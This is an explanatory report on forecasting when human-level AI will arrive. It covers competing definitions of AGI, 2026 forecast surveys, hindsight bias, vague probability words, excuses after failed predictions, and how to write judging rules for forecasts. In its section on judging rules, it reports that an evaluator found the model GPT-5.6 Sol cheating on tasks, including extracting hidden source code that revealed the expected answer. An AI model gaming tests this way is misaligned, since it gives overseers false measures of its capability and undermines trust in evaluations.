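# Recording AI timeline forecasts in advance, and judging skeptics who did not

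## What does it mean to forecast when AI will arrive?

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will match people across most intellectual work. Researchers, company heads, economists and amateur forecasters publish such estimates, and in 2026 their central dates ran from 2028 to mid-century and beyond. People who disagree about the date tend to say either something like "there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030" or something like "human-level AI is not coming any time soon".

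The speaker who says 50% by 2030 has made a forecast in the strict sense, because she has given a probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date (assuming, for now, that she has defined the event). She thinks such an AI is about as likely to arrive by the end of 2030 as not, so neither outcome should surprise her much. If it hasn't arrived by then, that doesn't refute her, but somebody who said 10% did better, and formulas exist to calculate how much better. Her forecast also commits her to a probability of at least 50% by 2035.

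"Not any time soon" commits its author to far less. "Soon" could mean within five years or fifty, and "not" could mean 60% sure or 99% sure. If human-level AI appeared next spring, he would plainly have been wrong. If it appeared in 2034, he could concede the point or answer that he never counted eight years as soon, and nobody could settle the matter from his words. He may still have excellent reasons for his view, and he may turn out to be right.

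Many real statements fall somewhere between these. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, wrote "We won't see AGI this decade", which gives a date but no probability. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also gave no probability when he told an interviewer that October that human-level AI could be two to three years off. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. People may therefore give dates in public for reasons besides forecasting.

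### A timeline is a curve

A forecaster's *timeline* is the way she spreads probability over the years in which AI might arrive. "50% by 2030" gives one point on it, and her answers for 2028, 2040 and 2100 would give more. A timeline is usually drawn as a cumulative curve, whose height at any year is the probability that AI has arrived by the end of that year. The curve never falls, because an AI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2040. It doesn't have to reach 100%, and any gap at the last year shown is the probability that AI arrives later or never.

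Here are two invented forecasters, answering about the same event.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 15% | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| Tom | 2% | 5% | 20% | 70% |

The median of a timeline is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Ines is at 30% in 2030 and 65% in 2040. If her curve rises in a straight line, it gains 35 points in ten years and needs 20 of them to reach 50%. That takes 10 × 20/35, or about 5.7 years, so her median is about 2036. Tom goes from 20% in 2040 to 70% in 2100, so he needs 30 of those 50 points. On a straight line that takes 36 years and gives a median of 2076, though a straight line over sixty years is only a crude approximation of anyone's beliefs.

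Ines puts 15% on AGI arriving in the next couple of years and 35% on it arriving after 2040 or never, so it would be wrong to say that she "predicts AGI in 2036". Both forecasters think 2028 will probably end without human-level AI, so they would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about that year.

Actual forecasts of when AI will arrive often cover a very wide range of dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had answered shorter-run questions accurately in earlier contests. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median date for one version of advanced AI as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Quoting only the median leaves out that 85-year range.

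### What counts as arrival

Ines and Tom were talking about the same event, but real forecasters often have different events in mind. The most common name for the event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This definition is loose enough that two forecasters can both use the term and mean different things.

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg separates "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". As The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports, the minimal kind handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while the full kind covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis uses "AGI" only for the higher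 bar. In remarks from January 2026 that Marcus quotes with approval, Hassabis requires every human cognitive capability, up to devising a theory like Einstein's or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Legg's date of 2028 and Hassabis's of 2028 or 2029 are close, but they may refer to events several years apart.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about a different milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than much of what people call AGI. The researchers' answers also vary greatly with the wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, compare two medians from one large 2023 survey. The median was 2047 for HLMI but 2116,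 69 years later, for the full automation of labor, even though the two sound similar. Framing the question differently while keeping the same definition can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

FRI's 2022 tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters' median was about 21% by 2050. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked superforecasters for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or a comparably deep transformation. The median was 13%. If both questions described the same event, a consistent forecaster couldn't give both answers, because the event can't be less likely to happen by 2070 than by 2050. The different definitions may not explain the whole gap, since more superforecasters answered the follow-up and it offered no incentives. Still, anyone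 who quoted either number as "what superforecasters think about AGI" would have misled people.

### Believers, skeptics and the rest

In this report, a *believer* gives substantial probability to human-level AI arriving within about a decade. A *skeptic* thinks it is unlikely to arrive in that period, or unlikely to arrive through current methods. Neither word implies that the person lacks reasons. Ines is a believer and Tom is a skeptic, and both could defend their numbers at length.

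Many people are neither believers nor skeptics. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years thinks it unlikely in that time, but likely enough to plan for. Marcus is harder to place than his reputation suggests. In one post he rules out AGI this decade but also says he is "100%" with Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years. If he means the dates as well as the reasoning, he is a skeptic about AGI by 2030 but close to a believer about AGI by 2036.

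A skeptic can also doubt any one of at least four claims while accepting the others: that machines can reach human level at all, that they will do so by a particular date, that today's methods will get them there, and that the economy will change much when they do. In its written reasons from 2022, one tournament team recorded the view that current research was "a dead end for AGI" and that the field would need something better than deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. That doubt about methods is compatible with almost any arrival date, depending on how soon one expects a better method.

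A forecaster can be fairly confident that AI will become very capable and still doubt that it will have a large economic effect. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100 was about 75%. Their median probability that world output would, in any year before 2100, beat its previous record by more than 15% was 2.75%. On those numbers, they expected AGI this century but did not expect it to cause explosive economic growth. Calling them believers or skeptics without saying about what would hide that difference.

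### How far apart forecasts were in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) contains the most carefully worded of the recent estimates. The institute asked its standing panel whether and when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote on the same page words the bar differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) The event counts as having happened once more than half the panel agrees it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, *if* it happens by then, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave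 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The "if" is easy to drop, and dropping it makes the experts sound more confident than they are. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To get to an even chance overall, one has to go far enough along the conditional curve to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point lies between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line puts it around 2057. (This is approximate, since multiplying two group medians doesn't give exactly what the median person would say.)

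The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published some of the earliest forecasts. Its nearest milestone is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group uses "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the 2028 and 2030 dates are not directly comparable with FRI's 2050.

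By August their timelines had shortened slightly. Brendan Halstead, giving his own numbers for the first time, put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model, run with his inputs, gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both because they felt too confident. In the same post, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters acknowledge that they had never settled whether they were predicting what will actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed things down. Some of them had been assuming one while their documentation implied the other. They have now chosen the second question, so these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. FRI's panel did not make its forecasts conditional on this, which is another reason the two sets of dates differ.

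Metaculus, a public website that combines probabilities entered by volunteers, falls in between. In March 2026, its median estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032. In April, its median for an easier target, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was 11 April 2028. By late July, the site's list of questions showed slightly later dates for both, October 2032 and 23 August 2028. The probabilities are also spread widely around these medians. In August 2025, when the general-AI median was July 2032, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by November 2027 and a 25% chance of arrival only after December 2041.

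Legg has held to roughly the same date for most of the past two decades. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and he thought it premature to say that anybody had already built AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he changed his forecast on 25 November, and presents the change in the context of a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to a second-hand account in the business magazine Inc. Russia, he went from 50% to 65%. Its Russian phrase for the deadline can mean "by 2028" or "before 2028", a possible difference of a whole year, and it refers to AGI without the word "minimal".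 If Legg still means minimal AGI and still expects full AGI three to six years later, the date to compare with FRI's demanding definition is somewhere in the early 2030s.

That narrows the gap between Legg and the FRI panel to about twenty years, and different meanings of "AGI" probably can't explain all of that. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view of the field as a whole. They say that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even after they agree on definitions.

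### Pre-registration

Pre-registering a forecast means publishing it or giving it a verifiable time stamp, along with the rules for judging it, before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasters borrowed the practice from experimental science. Scientists who pre-register a study record their hypothesis, the measurement that will test it and their planned analysis in a registry before collecting data.

Medicine made it routine to register studies in advance. In 2005 the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to publish new clinical trials only if investigators had registered them before enrolling the first patient. One worry was that investigators could choose their main outcome after seeing the results. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures twenty independent outcomes, each with the customary 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm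 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An investigator who is free to choose later can report that outcome as the one the trial was meant to test. Many psychologists took up pre-registration in the 2010s, after researchers repeated some of their field's well-known experiments and failed to get the same results.

Defining arrival in an AI timeline forecast is like choosing the outcome in the trial. Legg estimates that his two kinds of AGI will arrive years apart, and a forecaster who never said which kind he meant could choose between them after seeing what got built.

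## Why does it matter that a forecast was written down beforehand?

A written forecast guards against the forecaster settling on a convenient meaning of AGI after the event. He could do this without lying, because he may sincerely remember having meant it all along. Writing the forecast down also helps against vague wording, excuses after a miss, and people's habit of citing their hits and forgetting the rest.

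### Memory

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth measured how far people's memories of their own forecasts drift. They asked Israeli students to give a probability from 0% to 100% for each of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, and for a similar list about his visit to the Soviet Union that May. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space program. Nobody told the students that they would see the list again.

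Two weeks later for some students, and several months later for others, the psychologists presented the same outcomes in a different order and asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. They told anyone who had forgotten a number to give the one they would have chosen just before the trip. After that, the students marked which events they thought had happened. Of the 174 who made forecasts, 116 completed the second round, some by post.

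Among students whose errors leaned high or low, about three in four remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is the expected direction but not clearly different from chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the answers. For events that students thought had happened, the remembered probability was roughly 54% plus 0.37 times the original one, so an event first put at 60% was remembered as about 76%. For events they thought had not happened, 60% was remembered as about 45%. These figures are rough because the lines were fitted to medians, some of which were based on five or fewer answers. But the students clearly remembered the year as less surprising than it had been. They had originally given some events a 0% chance, and by their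 own account a tenth of those events then happened.

The bias seemed to grow with time. It showed up in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after several months, though the second figure counts some students twice and the difference is not quite statistically significant.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had missed the first round to estimate the probabilities they would have given. Their answers showed the same bias, to about the same degree. So having stated a probability beforehand seems to have given the other students little protection against the bias, but a record that somebody can go back and read does help.

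It is reasonable to revise a probability somewhat after the event. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, replacing each ball after it is drawn. The first four draws give two of each color, so the estimated chance of blue on the fifth is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that blue had been a little more likely than that. In the same way, someone who has just watched AGI arrive should think it had been more likely than she used to believe. Her mistake would be to report the new probability as the one she held in 2026.

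Bernstein et al. (2016) credit this experiment and another by Fischhoff with starting the scientific study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one had expected what happened. They also describe students who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely and later recalled thinking it likely, but the 1974 report gives no results for single events, so this example is best read as an illustration. Blank et al. describe the effect outside politics too: people who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and not China misremembered how confident they had been about its origin. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest but reliable average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who knows the outcome at around the 65th percentile of people who don't.

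If the Nixon result carries over to AI, memory should be least trustworthy after a sudden advance. The students' memories showed little systematic distortion for events that did not happen, such as a year ending without AGI would be. After an advance that surprised most people, skeptics may recall that they had half expected it, and believers may recall having been surer than they were. In a 1982 chapter quoted in the forum essay *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff explained that this is harmful because people who underestimate how often the past surprised them test their theories very weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

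### Vague words

Writing a forecast down preserves its wording, but people may still disagree about what it originally meant. In March 1951, the CIA's Board of National Estimates told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted the official, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

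Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched each term to a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. No term covered anything between 12% and 20%. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate. The table never became official. Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded one strong point to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

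In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed intelligence staff and found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions. Even "probable" can be read in different ways, however. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes an exercise in which 23 NATO analysts turned such words into numbers, and their figures for "probable" ranged from 30% to 80%. (Asterisk credits the exercise to Kent, while other accounts trace it to a 1977 handbook by Scott Barclay and colleagues.) This doesn't really contradict Wark's finding, because a single unusual answer can widen the range even when most of the group agrees.

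If "decades" means at least twenty years, then "AGI is probably decades away" means that AGI probably won't arrive before the end of 2046. Tom, the invented skeptic from the previous section, puts 20% on AGI by 2040 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between those two forecasts gives 25% by 2046, which leaves 75% for later or never. That is exactly Kent's figure for "probable", so Tom can honestly say the sentence. Ines, the invented believer, is at about 68% by 2046, which leaves 32%. By the lowest reading of "probable" among the NATO analysts, she could say it too. "Decades" could also mean thirty years, or only ten, and "soon" is ambiguous in the same way.

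The poets' worry about bogus precision applies to AI timelines, where nobody can claim to know the odds to the nearest percentage point. Kent himself dropped an early version of his table because its eleven grades drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. But fine distinctions sometimes carry information. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) include finer response scales among the methods that made forecasts of one-off geopolitical events more accurate. A forecaster who finds "27%" too precise can write "about a quarter", which readers can check just as well.

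### Excuses after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political experts' forecasts in the 1980s, after watching advisers on the left and the right explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. He gathered about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks. When their forecasts turned out wrong, few experts said their theory had been wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock grouped their explanations into seven defences. The table describes these in plain words, with invented examples from an AI believer whose date has passed and an AI skeptic proved wrong by a fast advance.

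| Defence | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast didn't hold | "I assumed nobody would slow down." | "I meant language models alone, without tools." |
| Something outside the theory intervened | "The chip shortage ruined everything." | "Nobody could foresee that much investment." |
| It almost happened | "They were one idea short." | "The whole approach very nearly stalled." |
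| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming." | "The wall is still coming." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Technology is chaotic." | "Technology is chaotic." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to prepare too early." | "Better to resist the hype." |
| The unlikely thing happened | "I never said it was certain." | "I never said it was impossible." |

Any of these defences can be true, but after the event a true one sounds just like an invented one unless the forecaster wrote something down beforehand. If governments slow AI development down, the AI Futures Project can fairly answer that the condition on its dates failed, because anyone can look up that condition. If a forecaster first mentions such a condition in 2031, readers have to take his word that he had it in mind earlier. The last defence can also be checked against a written record. Somebody who gives many events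 a 70% chance should be wrong about three times in ten, and a list of all those forecasts would show whether he was.

The excuse that "only the timing was off" deserves more suspicion in AI forecasting than in most fields. Many believers and skeptics disagree largely about timing, so a forecaster who excuses a wrong date may be excusing the whole forecast.

Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts commonly defended their own forecasts as near misses, but almost none of them offered the same excuse for a rival. Forecasters who had begun the project confident of their skill sounded by the end like radical skeptics about forecasting. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and "right mistakes". The worst performers, experts with one grand theory whom he called hedgehogs, still trailed the more eclectic "foxes". He could run that check only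 because he had everyone's original numbers.

He also used them to measure how far experts changed their minds. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that her view of a country is right and gives a rival's view 20%. She says in advance that some outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if the rival is. If the outcome happens, she should drop from 80% to 50% by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence), because her odds were 4 to 1 in her favor and the outcome was four times likelier on the rival's view. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* reports figures from Tetlock's book showing that foxes moved 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs 19%. At those rates, a fox in her position would drop to about 62% and a hedgehog only to 74%. The experts also misremembered their original probabilities, so the bias that Fischhoff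 and Beyth found in students affects professional political analysts too.

### Hits picked out afterwards

Suppose a commentator makes ten guesses over the years, each with a 20% chance of coming true, and records none of them. Later he mentions one that came true. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so he has about an 89% chance of getting at least one right, and on average he will get two. Even without special insight, he will very likely be able to say that he predicted something most people thought unlikely.

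If a forecaster had written down ten guesses at 20% each and two had come true, he would rightly look well calibrated. If people saw only the two hits, he would look like a prophet. With ten independent guesses, the chance of at least one hit is 89%. But guesses about AI tend to succeed or fail together, because many of them depend on how fast the whole field moves. If all ten succeeded or failed as one, the chance of any hit would be only 20%. Real sets of guesses mostly lie somewhere in between, so the 89% figure is better treated as a warning about lucky hits than as an estimate of how likely they are.

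Selection also works across people. If a hundred forecasters each pick a different year from 2027 to 2126, and AGI arrives during that period, one of them will have named the exact year. Even if she honestly wrote her forecast down beforehand, it is weak evidence of skill, because somebody was bound to be right. To judge her, people need to see the other ninety-nine forecasts or a second success from her.

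According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, Tetlock's hedgehogs made some remarkable calls, including the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But as a group they also predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing nation, and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, which was far above its level at the time. A lone forecaster who turns out to be right about AI, whether she predicts an early breakthrough or a long stall, may have real insight. But her one success can't show it when nobody knows how many lone forecasters there were or what else she predicted.

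A time stamp on a single forecast isn't enough, because a forecaster could seal ten contradictory predictions in ten envelopes and open only the one that turned out right.

### Does prediction count for more than explanation?

So far the case for writing forecasts down has rested on human failings. But philosophers of science have argued for almost two centuries about whether prediction should count for more even when everyone is honest and has a perfect memory. They disagree about whether a theory that predicted the facts deserves more belief than one that fits them equally well but was built to do so afterwards, which they call "accommodation". In the nineteenth century William Whewell thought that successful prediction gave a theory special support, and John Stuart Mill replied that it mostly impressed people who knew little science. John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill, arguing that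 if the theory and the evidence are the same, it can't matter which came first.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher gives strong intuitive support to the view that it matters whether a forecast was written down beforehand. One person writes down predictions for a hundred coin tosses beforehand, and the first ninety-nine are correct. Another person watches ninety-nine tosses, writes down the results, and adds a guess for the hundredth. Their lists are identical, and the same ninety-nine results support both. Yet almost everyone would trust the first person's prediction for the last toss and not the second person's. The chance of guessing even ten fair tosses correctly is 1 in 1,024, so someone who predicts ninety-nine correctly almost certainly has a method that works.

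That explanation partly supports Mill. The predictions impress people because they are evidence of a reliable method, and making them before the outcome only helps to show that the method is reliable. Eric Christian Barnes, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the dispute, distinguishes a strong claim, that prediction counts for more in itself, from a weak one, that it counts for more because it is a sign of something else that matters.

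Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defended a version of the weak claim in their 2004 paper *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theory overfits when it follows the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Suppose some measure of progress rises steadily, apart from some noise, and reads 1, 2, 4 and 5 in four successive years. The best straight line misses each point by at most 0.3 and forecasts 6.5 for the fifth year. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all four points exactly but forecasts 3 for the fifth year and −4 for the sixth.

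Someone who judges the two curves only by how well they fit the past would choose the cubic. A successful prediction of the fifth year guards against that mistake, because a theory fitted to the noise would probably have missed. Hitchcock and Sober argue that timing matters as evidence about overfitting, so it matters less when other evidence is available. If a scientist shows how she chose her theory, and her method penalized needless complexity, others can check for overfitting directly. She may deserve more trust than a scientist who made a successful prediction, since she used all the data and he used only part of it.

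People who never made AI timeline forecasts can therefore still have some support for their views. A skeptic has real support from a simple, long-standing argument that accounts for many known facts, and so does a believer whose trend line has few adjustable parts. But most explanations of AI progress are verbal, and nobody can count the adjustable parts of a sentence like "scaling works until it runs into diminishing returns". Someone who says this can decide where the diminishing returns begin after seeing the data. Readers can seldom check how someone arrived at such a loose theory, so an advance forecast is one of the few tests for overfitting that they have. However, a prediction that both sides would have made lends little support to either, even if someone wrote it down years ahead.

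## What should the record of a forecast contain?

A usable forecast record has seven parts: the event, the rules for judging it, probabilities for several dates, any conditions, a plan in case the chosen measure disappears, the date of writing, and a log of later changes. Most of these take a line or two. The rules for judging are much harder to write, and even experienced organizations have published rules that caused problems once results came in.

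### The event and the rules for judging it

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to avoid claims that anyone could refute. Some say that AIs can never reason, rather than that an AI will never beat a person at Go. Others say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, rather than that an AI will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. By the test in *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a good question has an objective answer by the deadline and a source that settles it. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" fails this test, but it would pass if it asked whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

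A precise event usually differs a little from what the forecaster cares about. An AI could pass the Berkeley exam and still be much less useful than a person with a PhD. The record should therefore state both the larger claim and the test used as a proxy for it, so nobody later mistakes one for the other.

A forecast that names a test can still be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Suppose that in August 2026 somebody gave a 40% chance to "an AI will score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 this year". On 3 September OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only its visible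 notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it did too.

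ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The Standard one compares models on equal terms, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The forecast of 85% is therefore wrong under one reasonable rule and right under another. A careful forecaster could have anticipated this, because OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) on 29 July. Neither score shows whether AGI has arrived. ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a top score wouldn't prove it, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

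Cheating caused a similar problem for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270.

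If a question had asked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would reach 24 hours, the answer would be no by the first method and yes by the other two. Specifying METR's standard method in the rules would help, but METR considers none of the three numbers robust, so the rules also have to specify whether such a figure counts. The 95% interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the rules should state whether the central estimate or the lower end must pass the threshold. A forecaster should also check who controls the source. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

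Some questions combine several tests, so that no single one decides the result. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is an early version of the site's question on "weakly general AI". It required one unified system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would win the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize;
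- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

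By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. But the question requires a single model to pass every test. A newer model could presumably do everything the older ones did, but someone has to demonstrate it, or its developers have to credibly say that it can.

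The Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) called it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an adversary trying to expose the machine. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so its judges can't settle whether an AI has passed. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". The SAT condition is hard to verify because outsiders can rarely check how many SAT exams a company's training data contains.

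Metaculus still listed the weakly general AI question as open in 2026. At one point that year its median was 3 September 2027, with a 25% chance of arrival before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance after 1 November 2029. Some of that uncertainty is about what AI systems will be able to do, but some must be about whether anyone will test a modern system on a 1984 video game in exactly the way the question requires.

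### The judge

The author of that question and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes over it by majority vote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the question about AGI had a single judge, Nick Bostrom. Somebody can settle the question simply by asking him, but forecasters then have to predict his standards as well as the technology, and he might raise those standards as machines improve. Anybody who copies the idea should also name a successor, because the judge may die before the question is settled. Bostrom was born in 1973, and the tournament's last date was 2100.

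The same tournament asked when a single system would pass a list of tests much like Metaculus's, and the superforecasters' median of 2060 for advanced AI comes from this question. Hadshar reports their answers about Bostrom for 2050 and 2100, and a straight line between those answers puts their median for his verdict at about 2077. The experts' medians are 2046 for the tests and about 2056 for Bostrom's verdict. Only about thirty superforecasters and a dozen or two experts answered these questions, so the exact gaps mean little, but both groups seem to have expected a system to pass the tests years before Bostrom was convinced.

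Letting a panel vote on the outcome reduces dependence on one person but makes the forecasts easier to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, and corrected it in 2025 after a critic objected. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. If a majority vote decides the question, the first expert thinks "rapid" has no chance and the second gives it 23%.

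Ideally, the person who judges forecasts has made none of them, because a judge who also forecasts has an interest in how the questions resolve. Eli Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, in which 421 people predicted that year's AI progress. He also made forecasts himself, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

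### Probabilities for several dates

A record should give probabilities for at least three or four fixed dates as well as a median year, because people answer differently when asked for one than for the other. The research group AI Impacts found this in its 2016 survey of AI researchers. It asked some of them how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their median answer was 40. It asked others for the probability of HLMI in 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the wording made no difference, the second group should have said about 50%.

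Changing the name of the event had a larger effect. HLMI covers every *task* that human workers do, while "full automation of labor" covers every *occupation*. Both are about what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2016 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 45 years and of full automation within about 120 years. The gap was still 69 years in the 2023 survey.

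These effects are large compared with the changes people look for in such surveys. Hadshar quotes notes in which one tournament team observed that the survey date for HLMI had moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years, so a change of wording could have hidden or reversed any change in opinion over those six years. An individual forecaster can guard against this by answering in both forms and reconciling the answers before publishing them. If Ines writes "median 2036" and then finds that she would give only 35% to AGI by the end of 2036, she has to change one of the two answers.

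### Conditions and lost measures

Many AI forecasts depend on nobody slowing development down. A forecaster can state this as a condition but needs to define it, because "if there is no pause" could refer to a company stopping work for two weeks or to a treaty. Suppose Ines defines a pause as governments halting the largest training runs for at least six months. She gives a 20% chance of a pause before the end of 2030. She puts the chance of AGI by then at 10% if there is a pause and 35% if there isn't. Her overall probability of AGI by then is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35%, or 30%.

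Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI reaches some milestone by a given date at 35% if there is no pause in AI development, 10% if there is one, and 30% overall. Judges can grade the conditional forecast whose condition was met and discard the other, much as prediction markets refund bets when a condition fails. They can grade the 30% either way. A skeptic or believer who gives only a conditional forecast might never be graded, so the record should include the overall probability too.

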